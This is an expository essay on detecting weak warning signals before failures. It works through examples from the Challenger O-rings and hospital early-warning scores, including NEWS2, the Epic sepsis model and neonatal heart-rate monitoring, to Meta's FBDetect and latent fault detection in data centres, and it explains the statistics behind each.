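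If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or 0.33%. That is strong evidence, though slightly weaker than it looks because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data. The seven damaged flights alone could not have provided this evidence, because four cold flights and three warm ones show no apparent pattern.

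Barry Turner had described a similar build-up in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after studying official reports on British accidents. He called the years before a disaster its incubation period. During this period, events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate, and people overlook or misunderstand them until one event forces everyone to see the rest differently. Turner's idea is broader than Vaughan's because it covers events unknown to most of the organisation, as at GM, as well as events familiar to all of it, as at NASA.

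### Are the signs only obvious afterwards?

Readers of these inquiries know which signals turned out to matter, but the people involved saw them among many others. Many shuttle components could destroy the vehicle if they failed, and Vaughan stresses that the O-ring signals looked mixed, weak or routine at the time, because flights with damage alternated with flights without any. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments, published in 1975, showed that people who have been told how an event turned out rate that outcome as having been more likely all along, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. Snowden warns in The Cynefin Co's *Needles in Haystacks* that hindsight makes everything clear but does not by itself produce foresight.

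Another problem with accident inquiries is that they examine only organisations that had accidents, so Turner's reports could not show how often other organisations ignore warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of organisations heading for a disaster have warnings in their files that they ignored, that 30% of all other organisations do too, and that one organisation in 1,000 is heading for a disaster. Ignored warnings would then appear in about 90% of inquiry reports, yet only 0.3% of the organisations that ignored warnings would be heading for a disaster.

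The objection applies less to some cases than to others. Young connected the switch to the airbags about seven years before the recall, and the Thiokol engineers raised the question of cold before the launch. Both used only information that existed at the time. At Milford Haven, a reviewer could have known in advance that one alarm every few seconds was too many, whatever fault caused them.

Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying signals before an accident happens. An alarm log covers every shift, including the thousands in which nothing happened, so it shows the false alarm rates that an inquiry cannot. ISA suggests tracking how many alarms stay on and the share of time a plant spends in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them. Near-miss reports serve a similar purpose for events that no instrument records.

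A near-miss report may not prevent an accident if it stays within one organisation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's own scheme, and United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all of US aviation.

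### Do better alarms and reporting schemes improve detection?

Fewer false alarms would probably help. Axelsson only supposed that a security officer would learn to ignore a monitor that was usually wrong, but Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested a related idea in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. About 90% of the participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be real, so they would ignore most alarms from an unreliable system, including most of the real ones.

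Evidence from working systems is much weaker. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, argues that better alarm handling makes correct and timely action easier. It cites a trade journal's estimate that plants lose 3% to 15% of their capacity to poor control during incidents and transitions. This economic argument does not show how many more faults operators detect after a redesign. The column on weak signals recommends alarm specialist Doug Rothenberg's method, which is to pick the few signals that might be more than noise, ask what is the worst thing each could mean, and look for evidence for or against it. The advice is sensible, but the column reports no test of it.

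*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a pilot at Boston Medical Center that changed the default settings of heart monitors and required nurses to answer some alarms that had previously reset themselves. Audible alarms fell by 89% without an increase in adverse events, which makes it plausible that most of the alarms had been useless. But the pilot covered only one unit, too few to show whether nurses detected more emergencies or whether the new settings occasionally missed one.

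The measured detection rate for reporting schemes is low. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital*, compared staff reports with a review of the notes from 1,006 admissions. The two methods together found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54, or 17%. The reporting system did worse with serious cases, picking up only six of the 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed the patient.

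A scheme like this can still detect a fault that keeps recurring. If a fault causes ten incidents and staff independently report each with a probability of 17%, the chance of at least one report is 84%. The chance of at least three, which might be enough for somebody to suspect a common cause, is only 23%. Raising the reporting rate to 34% would increase that to about 72%, though one person would still have to receive all the reports and recognise that they are related.

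## Does a combined risk score help the people who watch?

On hospital wards, staff often have a score that combines small changes in a patient's vital signs. Researchers have studied such scores more thoroughly than refinery alarms or incident reports, and have tested some in randomised trials. The trials matter because most studies test only whether a score predicts illness, and a score that predicts well can still be useless. Staff may ignore it or already suspect what it shows, and the treatment they give in response may make no difference.

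### Adding up vital signs

The standard score in England is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians (2017) revised as NEWS2. A nurse takes six routine measurements and gives each 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal in either direction. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The nurse adds up the points to get the score.

Suppose a patient has the readings below. The points come from the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

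| Measurement | Reading | Scores 0 if | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 94 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.2 | 36.1–38.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

Each abnormal reading is only just outside its normal range, and none scores the 3 points that would trigger an urgent review on its own, but the total of 6 does trigger one. A total of 1 to 4 requires an assessment by a nurse; 5 or 6 requires an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse; and 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

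The bands are coarse. If this patient took 20 breaths a minute instead of 21, the total would be 4 and no doctor would have to come. The score also adds the points as if the measurements were independent. Fever speeds up the pulse and breathing, so four of the six points could have one cause, which might be a minor infection. These simplifications lose information, but they let a nurse work out the score without a computer.

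The first version of NEWS also treated a single measurement scoring 3 as equivalent to a total of 5, so it used the largest score alongside the sum. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of a large set of patient data in which responding to single scores of 3 increased the workload by 40% but detected only 3% more of the bad outcomes. NEWS2 therefore gives a single 3 less weight.

In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) argue for responding to single abnormal signs instead of a combined score. Their hospital calls its rapid response team this way, and they report a faster response than with NEWS, which triggers a call at 7 points. But they also say their system has a lower activation threshold, which would speed up the response whichever score was used. A fair comparison would set both systems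 to the same false alarm rate.

### Does the score predict?

NEWS predicts fairly well. The College describes a test on 198,755 sets of vital signs from a British hospital, in which NEWS was better than 33 other early warning scores at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly need intensive care within 24 hours.

A computer can combine many more than six measurements. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical records company Epic Systems, uses a patient's electronic record to calculate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

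Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

These figures give a detection rate of 33% and a false alarm rate of 17%, so an alert almost doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated most of them promptly. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

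Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

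Even a high AUC could have been misleading, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly reflected that suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before the patient's treatment or tests.

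### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. In the table, each site's threshold gives a detection rate of 60%.

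| Health system | AUC | Base rate of sepsis | False alarm rate | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

This is a clear improvement on the old version, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. The new model also doesn't rely only on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

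The alert burden remains high. The model rescores everyone every 15 minutes, so one patient can produce many alerts, most of them long before sepsis or without any sepsis at all. This makes the figures in the last column much larger than the share of flagged patients with sepsis would lead one to expect. Base rates also matter, as in the earlier calculation for rare faults. MetroHealth has the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alarms are real than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

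The study leaves out some of the hardest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site. They also counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would count as not having it. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

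### Do staff act on it?

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses a sepsis warning system. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 18.7% lower, after adjustment for other differences. The review rates this result as at serious risk of bias because it compares teams that responded quickly with teams that did not. Better-staffed shifts may respond faster and also give better care in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. But staff may also respond faster to patients who are obviously very ill, which would hide some of the benefit.

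The same review describes a hospital that compared mortality before and after introducing a different sepsis model. Mortality afterwards was 17% lower than expected from earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. This design avoids comparing fast teams with slow ones, but anything else the hospital changed at the same time could have contributed to the difference.

Randomised trials avoid both problems only if staff follow the assignment. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial called CoMET, in which some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians preferred to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with displays. They evidently thought the displays were useful, but moving the patients made the two groups harder to compare. In two pilot trials of continuous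 monitoring, many patients did not receive the monitoring as planned or stopped it early.

The response also differs between hospitals. One system may send an alert to a named nurse, while another adds a number to a dashboard that nobody has to open. When the Royal College of Physicians designed NEWS, it noticed that unless hospitals standardise the response, a disappointing result could come from either a poor score or a poor response to a good one.

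### A trial in premature babies

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence that a combined score can save lives. They studied babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. Such a baby's heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows from time to time in the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis.

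The monitor combined three measures of the intervals between heartbeats: their standard deviation, their asymmetry (whether slowing is more pronounced than speeding up) and their sample entropy (how irregular the sequence is). It used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, to estimate the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. All three measures come from the same heartbeat data, and staff had to combine the result with everything else they knew about the baby, as the nurse in the earlier section did without a score.

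The monitor displayed the risk as a multiple of the average, updated it every hour and plotted the past five days. The average risk was 0.62%, so a baby at four times the average had about a 2.5% chance of proven sepsis in the next day. An alarm at that level would have been false about 39 times in 40. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later account by the trial team, stresses that the monitor had no alarms or thresholds and that the trial required no particular response. Staff had learned only that they should examine the baby and consider blood tests when the score rose.

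Between 2004 and 2010, the researchers randomised 3,003 babies in nine intensive care units. Every baby had the monitor, but staff could see the index for only half of them.

| Outcome | Index displayed | Index hidden | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (primary) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 8.1% | 10.2% | 0.04 |
| Deaths within 30 days of first proven sepsis | 10.0% | 16.1% | 0.01 |
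| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

The trial therefore missed its primary endpoint. The researchers had planned it to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of two days, but the outcome varied much more between babies than that plan implies. With the variation they found, the chance was only about one in three, so the result is weak evidence against a benefit.

The reduction in deaths is encouraging but fragile. It was one of four secondary outcomes, and the other three showed no significant difference. In a simple comparison of the two percentages, one more death in the displayed group would have raised the p-value above 0.05.

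The deaths after sepsis make the result more believable. There were 36 in the displayed group and 61 in the hidden group. That difference of 25 makes up most of the difference of 30 in deaths from all causes, as one would expect if staff recognised sepsis earlier. Staff who could see the index took about 10% more blood cultures, which suggests that they acted on it. The extra cultures are unlikely to have made the death rate look lower by finding milder infections, because the displayed group had slightly fewer babies with proven sepsis.

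Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013), in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, analysed the infections in the same trial. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* summarises the later findings: 11.8% of infected babies died when staff could see the index, compared with 19.6% when they could not, and more of the infected babies survived without impaired neurological development. These analyses use the same babies, so they do not replicate the trial. Two of its authors held shares in the monitor's manufacturer. A second trial by independent researchers, with deaths as the primary outcome, would provide much stronger evidence than another follow-up.

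### Do adult patients do better?

Trials in adults have not shown a clear benefit. Yin and colleagues found 28 randomised trials outside intensive care and combined the most comparable ones, six for each outcome below. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with ordinary care. Under their model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Type of monitoring | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for unplanned transfer to intensive care |
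|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Statistical or machine learning models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous measurement of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every range includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all the comparisons as very low, and say the results do not show that any type of monitoring is ineffective. The trials were too small. The analysis of deaths for continuous measurement had 927 patients, but detecting a 20% reduction would take about 8,262 patients.

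Transfers to intensive care are also hard to interpret, because a good score might prevent some and make others happen sooner. In CONCERN, one of the larger trials in the review, patients monitored with the score had more unplanned transfers but a lower risk of death.

The evidence on simpler early warning scores is similar. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, finds mixed results for mortality, mostly from non-randomised studies. The randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions. England's health service made NEWS2, one such score, mandatory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, but according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, there is limited evidence that responding to these scores improves survival.

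A score can only help patients whose care it changes, and there may be few of them. The first Epic model newly flagged 7% of septic patients. If these patients were as likely to die as other septic patients, and acting on all of their alerts had prevented a fifth of their deaths, total sepsis deaths would have fallen by about 1.4%. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 200 times as many patients as detecting a 20% reduction.

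This may partly explain the better result in premature babies. Staff cannot calculate the entropy of a heartbeat by eye, so the index gave them new information, whereas the first Epic model partly repeated what doctors already suspected. But no trial has compared a score that uses only new information with one that also uses doctors' orders, so this explanation is untested. The babies were also at high risk, with about a quarter developing proven sepsis during the trial.

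*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a trial in several hospitals that will add to the evidence on adults. The trial tests a model that predicts cardiac arrest. Groups of patients switch from ordinary care to the new system at different, randomly chosen dates (a stepped-wedge design), so that the researchers can separate the effect of the score from other changes over time.

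## How does automated telemetry find a fault too small to see on any one machine?

A hospital score combines a handful of measurements from one patient, whereas the operator of a large data centre may have measurements from hundreds of thousands of machines doing the same work. Each machine automatically records and sends data about its own state, known as telemetry. A fault that barely affects any one machine can be expensive across all of them, but the number of machines can also make it detectable.

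Meta runs millions of servers. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company looks for regressions, which are declines in performance that follow a change to code or settings. Meta's serverless platform, a shared pool of servers that runs code from many developers, has about 800 regressions a year. The median regression raises CPU use by only 0.048%, and about a tenth raise it by 0.005% to 0.01%. If nobody noticed that tenth, they would waste around 4,000 servers.

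### Measuring subroutines instead of whole servers

Suppose a code change raises average CPU use from 50% to 50.005%. In the simulation that Yoon and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, the CPU use of a single server has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is 2,000 times the shift. When an operator compares the averages before and after a change, the smallest difference that is reliably detectable is about

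Δ = T × √(σ²/n)

σ² is the variance of the measurements, n is the number taken after the change, and T is a constant that depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. The formula ignores the error in the average from before the change, because that average uses far more measurements. It has the same square-root gain as in the section on combining signals at one moment. Even at Meta, collecting enough measurements without reducing the variance would take weeks to years.

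FBDetect reduces the variance by measuring subroutines, the blocks of code that make up a program. If the extra 0.005% comes from one subroutine that used 0.1% of the CPU, that subroutine now uses 0.105%, a rise of 5%. The absolute rise is the same, but it is much easier to detect because the measurement leaves out most of the variation in the rest of the program.

FBDetect takes its measurements from stack traces, which list the subroutines a program is running at one moment, each called by the one before it. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 traces, FBDetect estimates that it uses 8% of the CPU time, including time spent in the subroutines it calls. Python needed a special profiler, because an ordinary one records the Python interpreter's subroutines instead of those in the developer's program. At its highest rate, one trace a second, the profiler slowed a test program by about 0.8%.

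No single machine could reveal the fault. FrontFaaS, Meta's serverless platform for PHP code, has more than half a million servers, and each supplies one trace a minute, or 240 in four hours. A subroutine with a 0.1% share appears in an average of 0.24 of those 240 traces. After the regression adds 0.005 percentage points to its share, the average is 0.252. Across half a million servers, the count rises from 120,000 to 126,000. If the traces are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 350, so the rise is 17 standard deviations. The same regression in a subroutine with a 10% share would also add 6,000 appearances, but that count has a much larger standard deviation, so the rise would be only 1.8 standard deviations.

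In Yoon and colleagues' simple model of the gain, a program consists of k independent subroutines of equal size. Each has 1/k of the program's variance, so Δ falls by a factor of √k. They estimate k at about 12,000 for the serverless platform, which would make Δ about 110 times smaller. They acknowledge that real subroutines are neither equal nor independent, so this number is only a rough guide. In their simulation with 1,000 subroutines, a regression of 0.005% could be detected with 50,000 servers instead of 50 million.

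Small services can make up for having few servers by sampling more often and waiting longer. Invoicer, a billing service on 16 servers, supplies about one trace per server per second, and FBDetect compares one day of its data with the previous 14 days. Invoicer's threshold is 0.5%, which is 100 times the lowest threshold for FrontFaaS.

Meta also tries to detect regressions before release. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which runs the old and new versions of a program on closely matched machines and can detect differences as small as 0.01%. After millions of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that matching the machines' data centre location mattered more than matching the make and speed of their memory. But tests on a limited number of machines can't fully reproduce production, so ServiceLab misses some faults.

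### From four million changes to about 200 reports

FBDetect monitors around 800,000 streams, including CPU shares, memory use, errors and response times. It first searches each stream for a point where the mean changed, using CUSUM and another statistical method. It keeps the change if a test gives a p-value below 0.01. Even if the noise fit the test's assumptions perfectly, a 1% false alarm rate on 800,000 healthy streams would give 8,000 false alarms in every round of checks.

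In production, server failures, traffic moving between data centres, and maintenance can each shift a telemetry stream for seconds or hours. Yoon and colleagues say that ordinary change detection would have a "false positive rate" of 99.7% at Meta. This is the share of alarms that are false, not the false alarm rate. The figure is also the share of changes that FBDetect's next filter discards, so it is accurate only if that filter is nearly always right.

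The table follows one month of sudden changes on FrontFaaS. The counts come from the ratios that Yoon and colleagues report.

| Step | Changes left |
|---|---|
| Detect a change in the mean | 3,960,000 |
| Discard changes that went away | 10,800 |
| Discard daily and weekly cycles | 8,500 |
| Discard changes below the size threshold | 5,100 |
| Merge repeats from overlapping time windows | 4,600 |
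| Merge similar changes in the same kind of measurement | 1,100 |
| Discard costs that only moved | 650 |
| Merge changes across kinds of measurement and times | 210 |

The filter for temporary changes took three attempts. The first version looked for a later change in the opposite direction, but a brief dip after a real regression could look like a recovery. The second checked whether the stream was returning to its earlier level, but it failed when the earlier period contained a spike, because the regression then looked normal by comparison.

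The current version divides the range of values into 20 buckets and counts a bucket as normal only if it holds at least 3% of the readings, so a short spike does not become part of the baseline. It keeps a change if most of the new readings fall outside the normal buckets. Otherwise, the change must be large compared with past readings, persist as a trend and still be present in the last few readings.

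One of these checks limits how small a shift FBDetect can report, because it requires the 90th percentile of the new readings to exceed the 95th percentile of the old ones. For a bell curve, this takes a shift of about 0.36 times the stream's standard deviation. A CUSUM could detect a smaller shift given more time, but FBDetect would then discard it unless the new readings formed a new pattern. Reducing the noise before looking for changes therefore makes a small shift both easier to detect and more likely to pass this check.

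Waiting to see whether a change lasts also delays the report. For the smallest regressions on FrontFaaS, FBDetect compares a four-hour period with the ten days before it, then examines the next six hours. A second set of rules runs in parallel with a 3% threshold and no extra wait.

Measuring subroutines separately can cause a false alarm when code moves between them. If a developer moves code from one subroutine to another in the same class (a group of related subroutines), the first subroutine's usage might fall from 0.30% to 0.25% while the second's rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The second change looks like a 50% regression, but the class still uses 0.40%, so nothing has got worse. FBDetect checks for this in several kinds of group, such as a subroutine's callers or all the subroutines that one code change touched. It skips groups whose usage is much larger than the regression, because normal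 variation in the group's total could hide it.

One fault can raise the share of every subroutine that calls the slow one, and can also affect throughput. FBDetect merges such changes by comparing their timing, the names of the subroutines, the stack traces they share and the code changes that might have caused them. After the first filter has removed the temporary shifts, the three merging steps together shrink the list of changes by a factor of about 14, and the three remaining filters shrink it by a factor of less than 4.

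Finally, FBDetect ranks the code changes that went live just before the regression. In an example from the paper, a subroutine's share rises from 0.09 to 0.14 after a code change modifies two related subroutines. Traces that also contain either of those two account for 0.07 of the 0.09 before the change and 0.11 of the 0.14 after it. That is 0.04 of the 0.05 increase, so the code change could explain 80% of the regression. FBDetect also compares the wording of the code change with the details of the regression, and looks for other measurements that changed at the same time.

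### How good are the reports?

All of the evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who were all affiliated with Meta, the system's operator, and nobody outside the company can rerun the tests on its data. In one month, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS. Developers confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, marked 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and did nothing about the other 24. Among the classified reports, 70% were real. That figure would be 23% if all the unclassified reports were false and 90% if they were all real. Even 23% would be tolerable, because a FrontFaaS developer receives a report only about once every four years.

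Reports of tiny regressions do not seem to be less reliable than reports of larger ones. The median confirmed regression was 0.048%, compared with a median of 0.062% for the false reports, and the smallest confirmed regression was 0.005%. Fifteen of the 21 false reports came from resource use that had moved rather than increased.

Missed regressions are harder to count, because developers are unlikely to notice a regression of 0.005% that FBDetect has missed. Yoon and colleagues checked the four performance incidents on FrontFaaS in 2023. FBDetect had detected two, but developers did not act in time. For the third, nobody had connected the relevant measurement to FBDetect, and the fourth did not come from a change to code or settings. They also searched three years of incidents across the company and found one that FBDetect had wrongly dismissed as work that had only moved from one part of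 the code to another. These findings are good evidence that FBDetect seldom misses large regressions, but they provide little evidence about small ones.

The comparison with other software is weaker. Yoon and colleagues tested three algorithms from Yahoo's EGADS on 107 streams in which FBDetect had reported a regression and about 35,000 in which it had not. They checked the 107 reports by hand and found that 76 were real, but they assumed that FBDetect had missed nothing in the other streams. With the false alarm rate limited to 2%, the best EGADS algorithm missed 84% of the 76 real regressions. Because of the assumption, any real regression that only EGADS detected would have counted as a false alarm. The test therefore shows that EGADS could not reproduce FBDetect's results, but it does not measure how many regressions FBDetect missed.

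FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions, and for 71 of those 75 the real cause was among its top three suggestions. Developers found the cause of only six more by hand. Many regressions have no single cause, for example when a new feature that is expected to use more CPU arrives in many separate code changes.

Yoon and colleagues also say that the regressions FBDetect catches on FrontFaaS each year would otherwise waste more than half a million servers. To waste that many, 800 regressions would have to average about 0.12% of the platform each, which is plausible given the reported sizes. But their figure assumes that nobody would have noticed the larger regressions without FBDetect, so the real saving is probably smaller.

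FBDetect pools evidence across machines and over time, but it tests each stream separately and does not add up weak evidence from different subroutines. It therefore suits a fault that is dense across machines and sparse across subroutines. A change that made every subroutine 1% slower would leave each one's share unchanged. FBDetect could detect that change only in a coarser measurement, such as a service's maximum throughput, for which the listed threshold is 5%.

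FBDetect may also miss slow drift, even though it has a separate method for gradual changes. That method uses the higher of two averages as its baseline, one from the start of the historical period and one from the start of the period under test. For Meta's advertising services, the longer of the two test periods is nine days and the threshold is 0.1%. A rise in CPU use of 0.01% a day would add up to almost 4% in a year, but it might never raise an alarm because it would reach only about 0.09% in nine days.

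### Comparing machines that should behave alike

A single bad server among half a million barely affects the totals that FBDetect monitors. An operator can find it by comparing each machine with the others at the same moment. *Latent Fault Detection in Large Scale Services* (Gabel, Schuster and colleagues, 2012) uses this approach to look for latent faults, which make a machine behave slightly oddly before it fails. Fixed thresholds are a poor way to find these faults. Gabel (2013) explains in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large Datacenters* that the workload and the software keep changing, so engineers have to keep adjusting the thresholds, often only after something has gone wrong. Comparing machines avoids these adjustments if the machines have similar hardware, do the same job and share the work evenly.

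One method, the sign test, treats a machine's measurements as a point in space, with one dimension per measurement. Every five minutes, it draws an arrow of length 1 from every other machine's point towards this one and averages the arrows. A healthy machine has others on all sides, so most of the arrows cancel out. The test then averages the results over 24 hours. Random deviations shrink in this average because they point in different directions at different times, but the average arrow for a machine that is always slightly too busy stays long.

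For 4,500 machines and a 1% chance of any false alarm, the formula requires a machine's arrow to be at least 0.31 longer than the average one, on a scale where the maximum length is 1. With only one hour of readings, it would have to be 1.5 longer, which is impossible. The test can't flag any machine until it has at least 28 readings, which take 2 hours and 20 minutes to collect.

Gabel and colleagues tried three tests on about 4,500 machines that served the index of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They counted a machine as failing if Microsoft's existing health checks reported a problem during the follow-up period. The table gives the results of the Tukey test, which flags machines that are often near the edge of the cloud of points. The base rates follow from the other three columns.

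| Follow-up | Base rate of failure | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged machines that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5% | 24% | 2.3% | 14% |
| 7 days | 8% | 15% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 14 days | 18% | 9% | 1.1% | 65% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because nearly a fifth of all machines failed within two weeks anyway. A flag multiplied the odds of failure by about 8 to 11 across the follow-up periods. In a separate sample of 80 failures, two of the tests detected 20% to 25% a day in advance with very few false alarms. Most of the other failures may have had no earlier symptoms, as when a software upgrade fails.

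The test is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm, so it should flag a healthy machine on no more than one day in 100. In practice, it flagged about 40 machines a day that did not go on to fail. Gabel and colleagues inspected some of these and found unlogged failures and machines that were misconfigured or slow, which may explain part of the excess. But the guarantee also assumes that successive readings are independent, and readings taken every five minutes from one machine seldom are.

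The results were much worse for a backup service with about 300 machines, where at most 8% of flagged machines failed within 14 days. At least 30% of the failures in that service's logs were spurious, so this test was not very informative.

If every machine installs the same bad update, they all shift together and none stands out, however serious the fault. During a gradual upgrade, healthy machines can stand out because they are running different versions. The Tukey test became less accurate during upgrades at Bing and recovered afterward. FBDetect compares current data with past data, so it can detect the bad update but not a single bad machine.

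The method also fails when machines share the work unevenly. Gabel, Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Latent Fault Detection With Unbalanced Workloads*, applied the three tests to the Japanese supercomputer TSUBAME2 and found them no better than guessing. They instead compared the relationships between measurements. In an invented example where each request should take 2% of a machine's CPU, a machine using 15% for three requests is faulty, even though a healthy machine handling eight requests uses 16%. The new method learns such relationships from all the machines at each moment and scores how far each machine departs from them.

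The method did better than the old tests on the supercomputer, but at low false alarm rates it was still no better than guessing. The logs did not record which machines were working on the same job, so the researchers had to infer this from when the machines became busy and idle. They also propose a faster version, which flags a machine after three abnormal readings in a row. If a healthy machine has a 1% chance of giving each abnormal reading, it has a one-in-a-million chance of giving three in a row. Across 10,000 healthy machines, the chance of at least one false alarm is then about 1%. This calculation again assumes that the readings are independent. The supercomputer test used the slower version.

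A monitor that combines different kinds of sensors also needs their scores on a common scale, as with the p-values described earlier. M2AD (2025), a method for data from many sensors, calibrates the scores to make them comparable. Like any baseline from past data, the calibration may already include the fault.

### Counting reports against one processor core

Some processors have a core (a unit that carries out instructions) that occasionally gets a calculation wrong but otherwise works normally. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) attributes these errors to small manufacturing defects and reports a few such cores per several thousand machines. A single wrong result or crash looks like a software bug. Google therefore looks for suspect reports concentrated on one core, because most software bugs would produce reports from many cores.

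Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 machines have 100 cores each, and three of the 300,000 cores are faulty. Each faulty core produces an average of three suspect reports a month, while software bugs produce another 300 a month, spread randomly across the cores. Only about 3% of the reports would come from faulty cores. But a healthy core has only about a 1 in 2 million chance of getting two or more reports in a month, so the whole fleet would average about 0.15 such cores a month. A faulty core has an 80% chance of getting two or more, so about 94% of the cores with at least two reports would be faulty.

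In practice, false reports are not spread randomly across cores. A healthy core will look faulty if a buggy program keeps running on it. A design defect that affects every core will look like a software bug because its reports are spread evenly. The method also requires someone or something to notice the wrong result. Hochschild and colleagues present their paper as a call for research and describe their ideas for detecting and isolating faulty cores as speculative, so the paper is better evidence that the problem exists than that any particular method solves it.

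### Reports from a component's clients

A component can pass its own health check while failing the programs that use it, which engineers call a gray failure. In *Passive Realtime Datacenter Fault Detection and Localization*, Roy, Zeng and colleagues (2017) note that network switches and links can drop or delay some data packets without any clear sign of a fault.

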